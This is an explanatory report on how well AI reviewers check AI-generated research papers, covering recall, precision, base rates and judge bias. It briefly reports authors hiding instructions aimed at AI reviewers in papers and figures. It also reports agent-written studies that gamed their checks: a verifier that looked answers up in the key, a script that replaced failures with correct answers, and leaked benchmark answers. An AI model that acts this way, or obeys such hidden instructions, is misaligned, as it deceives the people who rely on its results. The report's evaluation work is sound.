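Specialists are the best judges of a finding, but there are too few to check everything agents produce. The Autonomous Policy Evaluation project (APE) at the University of Zurich used AI to write 1,000 economics papers between January and April 2026. At ten hours per paper, a specialist would need more than five years of full-time work to check them all. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) explain in *Verifying the Verifiers* that they did not know how good the papers were, because skilled reviewers cost too much. They turned to AI reviewers, and then had to find out whether those were reliable.

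An AI reviewer's usefulness depends partly on what it can see. A text-only reviewer has just the paper, like most human referees, and can notice that two tables disagree, that an equation is wrong or that a conclusion is too strong. A reviewer with the run record can also read and run the code to find out whether a suspected flaw changes the result.

### Three AI reviewers at a conference

*Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) describes a conference held in October 2025 that used AI systems as both authors and reviewers. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each scored all 253 complete submissions from 1 to 6. The organisers had refined the reviewing instructions on ICLR papers so that the AI scores would follow those of human reviewers. The 79 papers that averaged at least 4.0 then went to human experts, who did not see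 the AI reviews, and the organisers accepted 48.

| Reviewer | Average score | Average distance from the human score (79 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.30 | 0.91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.0 | 1.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.23 | 2.73 |

A paper with an average score would have passed the 4.0 mark if Gemini had been the only reviewer, but would have failed with either of the other two. Gemini called one paper "groundbreaking" and "technically flawless", while the human reviewer suspected that its authors had reported only their positive results.

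The comparison with human scores is somewhat unfair to Gemini. The 79 papers were those the AI reviewers rated highest, so they probably include some that a reviewer had overrated. Human experts did not score the other 174, so nobody knows how many good papers the AI reviewers rejected.

The reviewers did find real problems. One noticed that a paper's text gave 0.0148 for a statistic that was 0.005 in the table, a contradiction visible from the paper alone. But the reviewers missed most of the mismatches between papers and code that *FabScore* later flagged.

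Authors can also try to manipulate an AI reviewer. The conference's software caught two papers with instructions aimed at the reviewers, and the organisers rejected both. *No. 036* (Torres, 2026), an issue of a newsletter about AI in science, mentions later cases in which authors hid such instructions in published figures. Anyone who uses AI reviewers should first scan both the text and the images for hidden instructions.

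### What running the code adds

*A Society of AI Scientists*, by Rehaan Ahmad, Samuel Schmidgall and colleagues, published on November 19, 2026, reports a much larger experiment. Over twelve weeks, 936 agents run by 35 laboratories wrote 936 studies and reviewed each other's work. People chose the topics and budgets but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. About two-thirds of the agents ran on Claude models. Maier (2026) describes the results in detail in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*.

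The agents kept a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers to the output files behind them. They audited headline findings by recomputing them from these files, and reproduced every claim they tested. In the first laboratory, 20 of 62 agents publicly withdrew or changed their own claims before publication, 32 times in total. Agents also reported many disappointing results, with only 22.6% of the studies supporting their main hypothesis.

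In the final week, one laboratory's agents founded a journal. It handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65 in model fees, or less than four cents each. Its text-only referees caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts, but they also raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, because these openly disclosed the limitation. The journal's editor, also an agent, said that text-only referees "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one". Overall, 11 of their 21 objections were justified, barely better than chance.

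The test used only 16 pairs of drafts, so the exact rates are uncertain. The design is still worth copying, because testing only the broken drafts would have made the referees look useful.

The editor did better by reading code. When the referees stopped work because their credit had run out, it examined three waiting submissions and found a serious problem in each within 15 minutes:

- A program that was supposed to verify answers looked them up in the answer key.
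- A prompt gave the model the functions that it was supposed to discover.
- A script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer.

After the editor's warning, another agent audited its own submission, found that benchmark answers had leaked into the experiment, and withdrew the paper. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

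Running the code can also show how much a flaw matters. A guest editor turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the papers' data. Of the 156 criticisms that the referees had called major, 77 (49%) overturned the headline conclusion, as did 24 of the 120 minor ones (20%). An editor who treated only the major criticisms as fatal would have been wrong about half of them and missed almost a quarter of the criticisms that overturned a conclusion.

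An AI reviewer with access to the code should therefore test each serious objection by changing the analysis to address it and reporting the headline result before and after. Suppose a reviewer objects that a tutoring study counted some pupils twice. If removing the duplicates changes the estimated gain from 6.0 points to 5.8, the paper needs a small correction, but if the gain falls to 0.3, the conclusion fails. Someone should also check the reviewer's script, because a bug in it could make a sound result look wrong.

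The agents were much worse at interpreting results. Of 552 abstracts that reported a null result, 68% presented it as proof of no effect. The agents' journal flagged overclaiming in about three-quarters of its submissions. In one study, agents plotted thousands of error messages from an overloaded service as a "collapse" in a model's ability to improve itself. Rerunning the code would produce the same plot, so someone has to check what the data points represent.

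### The comparison with human papers

Ahmad and colleagues also compared 202 of the agents' papers with matched human preprints from the same months. On a 10-point scale, the agents' papers scored 2.08 points higher for keeping claims in line with the evidence, 2.01 higher for experimental rigour and 1.27 higher for the detail needed to reproduce the work. The human papers scored 0.39 higher for novelty and 0.30 higher for significance. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) reported that the agents had produced more rigorous research than humans.

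That reading is too generous because the scores came from two Gemini models that were given only the text, without the authors' names. A text-only judge can detect that a paper describes careful controls but cannot verify that anyone applied them. The same study also tested 21 configurations of text-only AI judges on passages with scrambled word order, and all of them failed this basic check.

The agents' advantage also came entirely from the first laboratory, which used a structured procedure for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human ones. The comparison is therefore better evidence for that laboratory's procedure than for the rigour of AI agents in general. This is still encouraging because other laboratories can adopt the procedure.

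A second comparison, on continual learning (teaching a model new tasks without making it forget old ones), strongly favoured people. Of 166 human papers accepted at major conferences, 90% introduced something new, such as a method, a benchmark or a phenomenon, compared with 20% of 125 agent studies. The human papers were also more likely to propose a solution that beat the strongest existing one (76% against 11%). Conferences select papers partly for novelty, so the gap between agents and ordinary human work is probably smaller. Maier concludes that the agents were reliable at checking numbers against outputs and code against claims, but much less reliable at judging what the numbers meant.

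### How many errors AI reviewers find

Recall is the share of errors that a reviewer finds. Researchers need a complete list of the errors to measure it, and real papers do not come with one, so they often plant errors in sound papers. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), for example, a program looks for suitable equations and passages, and a language model rewrites some of them to introduce an error. The simplest errors are a flipped sign or a changed number. The researchers checked a sample of 40 errors by hand to confirm that they were real.

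Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott used this approach for studies of public policy. They classified the errors such studies can contain, then tested how many AI reviewers found. The first reasoning models found around 30% of the errors. About eighteen months later, in February 2026, the best models found five in six, and in July OpenAI's Codex 5.6 Sol found 99%. The lowest price for finding half the errors fell about 90-fold in a year. Results from 2025 are therefore a poor guide to what AI reviewers can find now.

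The 99% figure applies to papers with a single planted error. Recall fell when a paper contained several, although not every new model has been tested on such papers. The reviewers' stated confidence was also too unreliable for deciding which papers a person could safely skip.

Planted errors have practical advantages over natural ones, the mistakes that authors make themselves. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) points out that researchers can control the type and severity of a planted error, and that a reviewer can't find the answer online. With a retracted paper, the reviewer might find the retraction notice.

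But planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones, because language models often write them and may tend to produce the kinds that other language models recognise. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a test with 100 errors planted in ten papers. It cautions that nobody knows how well such results carry over to natural errors, or how common each kind of natural error is.

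Reported recall is lower on natural errors. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) covers 29 errors in 26 mathematics and computer science papers that their authors or journals later corrected or retracted. Gemini 3.1 Pro found just over half of these errors without special tools. This result is not directly comparable with the 99%, because the models and fields differed. The sample also contains only errors that somebody had already noticed, so recall on all natural errors could be lower still.

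The tool in *sciwrite-lint* (2026) had much better results on planted faults than on real papers. It found 67 of 68 planted faults in citations and cross-references, with no false alarms. On real papers, an AI judge examined 379 of the tool's most important findings and considered 14% true, 60% false and 26% uncertain. Most false alarms arose when the tool searched for a reference by title and failed to find it. Agents4Science used a similar search, which flagged at least one reference in 56% of the submissions, so some of the flagged references probably exist.

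### What a flag is worth

Precision, the share of flags that are correct, matters as much as recall when judging a reviewer, because a reviewer that flags every paper has a recall of 100%. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) describes three open models that reported "clear errors" in most of the published articles they read. The share of articles flagged depended much more on the model than on the journal. A spot check found that some of the reported errors were not errors and others were real but minor, such as a missing decimal point.

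Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott also measured precision by having an expert judge the findings. They tested an earlier model, Codex 5.5, because it had the best recall at the time, so their precision results don't apply to the model that reached 99% recall.

Precision also depends on the base rate, which is the share of papers that contain an error in the first place. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 papers have a serious error. In this invented case, an AI reviewer catches 99% of the flawed papers and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones. It flags 99 flawed papers and 45 sound ones, so only 99 of the 144 flagged papers, about 69%, are truly flawed. If b is the base rate, r the recall and f the false alarm rate, the formula is:

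precision = b × r ÷ [b × r + (1 − b) × f]

The table keeps the false alarm rate at 5% and changes the other two values:

| Flawed papers in 1,000 | Recall | Papers flagged | Share of flagged papers truly flawed | Flawed papers missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 59 | 17% | Fewer than 1 |
| 100 | 99% | 144 | 69% | 1 |
| 100 | 50% | 95 | 53% | 50 |
| 800 | 99% | 802 | 99% | 8 |

A reviewer whose flags are almost all correct in a weak collection of papers can be wrong about most of its flags in a strong one. The false alarm rate must also be calculated for the whole paper, not for each question. If a reviewer asks ten questions about each paper and each has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the reviewer will flag about 40% of sound papers.

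Two checks of economics papers show how much the base rate can vary. Cowen (2026), in *AIs vs. humans in economics papers*, quotes an article in *The Economist* that reports both. In one, an AI verifier found at least one severe error in 842 of the 1,000 APE papers. Even if the verifier had caught every flawed paper and wrongly flagged half of the sound ones, 68% of the papers would have to be flawed to produce that many flags. It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that most of these papers have a severe error, but less safe to rely on the verdict on any single paper.

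The second check covered 100 papers accepted by five leading economics journals. Several AI models reviewed them, and a person then looked for serious errors. This process flagged 4,158 issues, about 42 per paper, but only about one paper in ten had a grave error. When grave errors are this uncommon, false alarms could easily outnumber real errors, so the human check was important. The error rate is not directly comparable with the one from the first check, because the procedures differed.

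An AI reviewer's flags still need to be sorted even when it has rerun the code. Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026), in *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, used AI to rerun the calculations in 4,452 published packages of data and code. The AI flagged discrepancies in 3,460 (78%) of the articles or their appendices. A discrepancy could be anything from a misprint in an appendix to a wrong headline result, so this does not mean that 78% of the articles are unreliable.

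A second review can remove many false alarms. Suppose another reviewer examines the 144 flagged papers, confirms 90% of the flawed ones and clears 95% of the sound ones. About 89 flawed papers and 2 sound ones remain flagged, which raises precision to about 98%. This calculation assumes that the two reviewers make independent mistakes. If the second repeats all of the first one's false alarms, the extra review removes none of them.

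### When another model does the judging

GPT-6-Astra, the judge in *Into the Unknown*, graded its own papers along with those of the other agents. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh and colleagues regraded 30 of the papers with Claude Opus 5.5, using the same instructions and questions. GPT-6-Astra had passed 6 of the 30 on integrity, and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 12.

The two judges reached the same verdict on 22 papers. Opus passed seven that Astra had failed and failed one that Astra had passed. They agreed on about 81% of individual integrity questions. On papers it graded repeatedly, each judge matched its own earlier answers at least 93% of the time. Running one judge several times therefore does not show how much the result depends on the choice of judge.

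Opus was the more lenient judge, but nobody settled the disagreements by hand, so it is unclear which judge was more accurate. Reports of a pass rate should always name the judge that was used.

There is also a risk of favouritism, because language models can recognise their own writing and tend to prefer it. A judge that is lenient with everyone is not necessarily biased, so the test is whether it is especially lenient with agents from its own company:

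| Agents built by | Papers | Integrity questions failed, Astra as judge | Integrity questions failed, Opus as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 | 3.5% | 1.3% |
| Anthropic | 13 | 16.7% | 8.1% |
| Developers of open-weight models | 9 | 27.6% | 23.9% |

Switching the judge from OpenAI's model to Anthropic's lowered the failure rate of Anthropic's agents by 8.6 percentage points, more than for either other group. Favouritism could produce this pattern, but the difference between groups is not statistically significant. OpenAI's agents also started with a failure rate of only 3.5%, so theirs could not have fallen by as many points. In relative terms, it fell by more (63%) than that of Anthropic's agents (51%). The judges also ran in different software with different access to files, which could have affected the results.

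Both judges ranked the three groups in the same order, with OpenAI's agents first. That makes it less likely that these agents did well only because an OpenAI model graded them. Benchmark designers should still use judges from at least two companies and have people settle a sample of the disagreements.

MoltJournal, an AI journal that Torres describes, draws its review panels from different model families where possible. This should reduce shared blind spots, but different models can still have the same misconceptions or miss the same information. A reviewer from any family will struggle to detect selective reporting if it sees only the chosen analysis, as happened when analyses with opposing conclusions about immigration both passed review.

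### Dividing the work

*No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026) tested different checks, separately and together, on an artificial collection of scientific measurements in which 15% of the records contained an error. A check based on known relationships in physics found 33% of the errors and almost never raised a false alarm. Comparing reports of the same quantity found 58%. An AI model found 72%, but only 84% of its flags were correct. Together, the checks found 81% of the errors, and 85% of their flags were correct.

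The combination found the most errors, but its precision only about matched the AI model's because it accepted a flag from any one check. It is better to record which check raised each flag, so that near-certain errors can be treated differently from suspicions.

Programs should run the first round of tests on AI-generated papers. They can trace numbers to files, look up references, rerun the saved code and check formal proofs. Numbers and proofs that pass need no further check of that kind, and failures should usually go to an AI reviewer.

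AI reviewers should then work through the full run record. They can compare the method section with the code, look for data leakage and unreported attempts, and test each serious criticism by running code. It is safest to use a reviewer model from a different company than the agent that wrote the paper. Reviewers should pass on their scripts and output so that a specialist can check an objection in minutes.

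Specialists should settle the remaining disputes and judge what the results mean. They are most needed to decide whether the evidence is of the right kind, whether a null result is informative, and whether the conclusion is too broad. They may also need to find some flaws themselves. Cowen quotes the economist Alexis Akira Toda, who found that for papers on economic theory, AI makes it less work to check a suspected flaw but "does not yet reliably substitute for the human judgment" that locates it.

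Specialists should also read a random sample of the papers that passed every automated check, because nothing else will reveal what those checks miss. If they read 60 such papers and find no serious errors, the true error rate among the papers that passed is probably below 5%. In the invented example with 100 flawed papers, a reviewer with 99% recall would pass 856 papers, only one of them flawed, so a sample of 60 would probably contain no flawed papers. If its recall on natural errors were really 50%, it would pass 905 papers, 50 of them flawed, and the sample would contain about three flawed papers.
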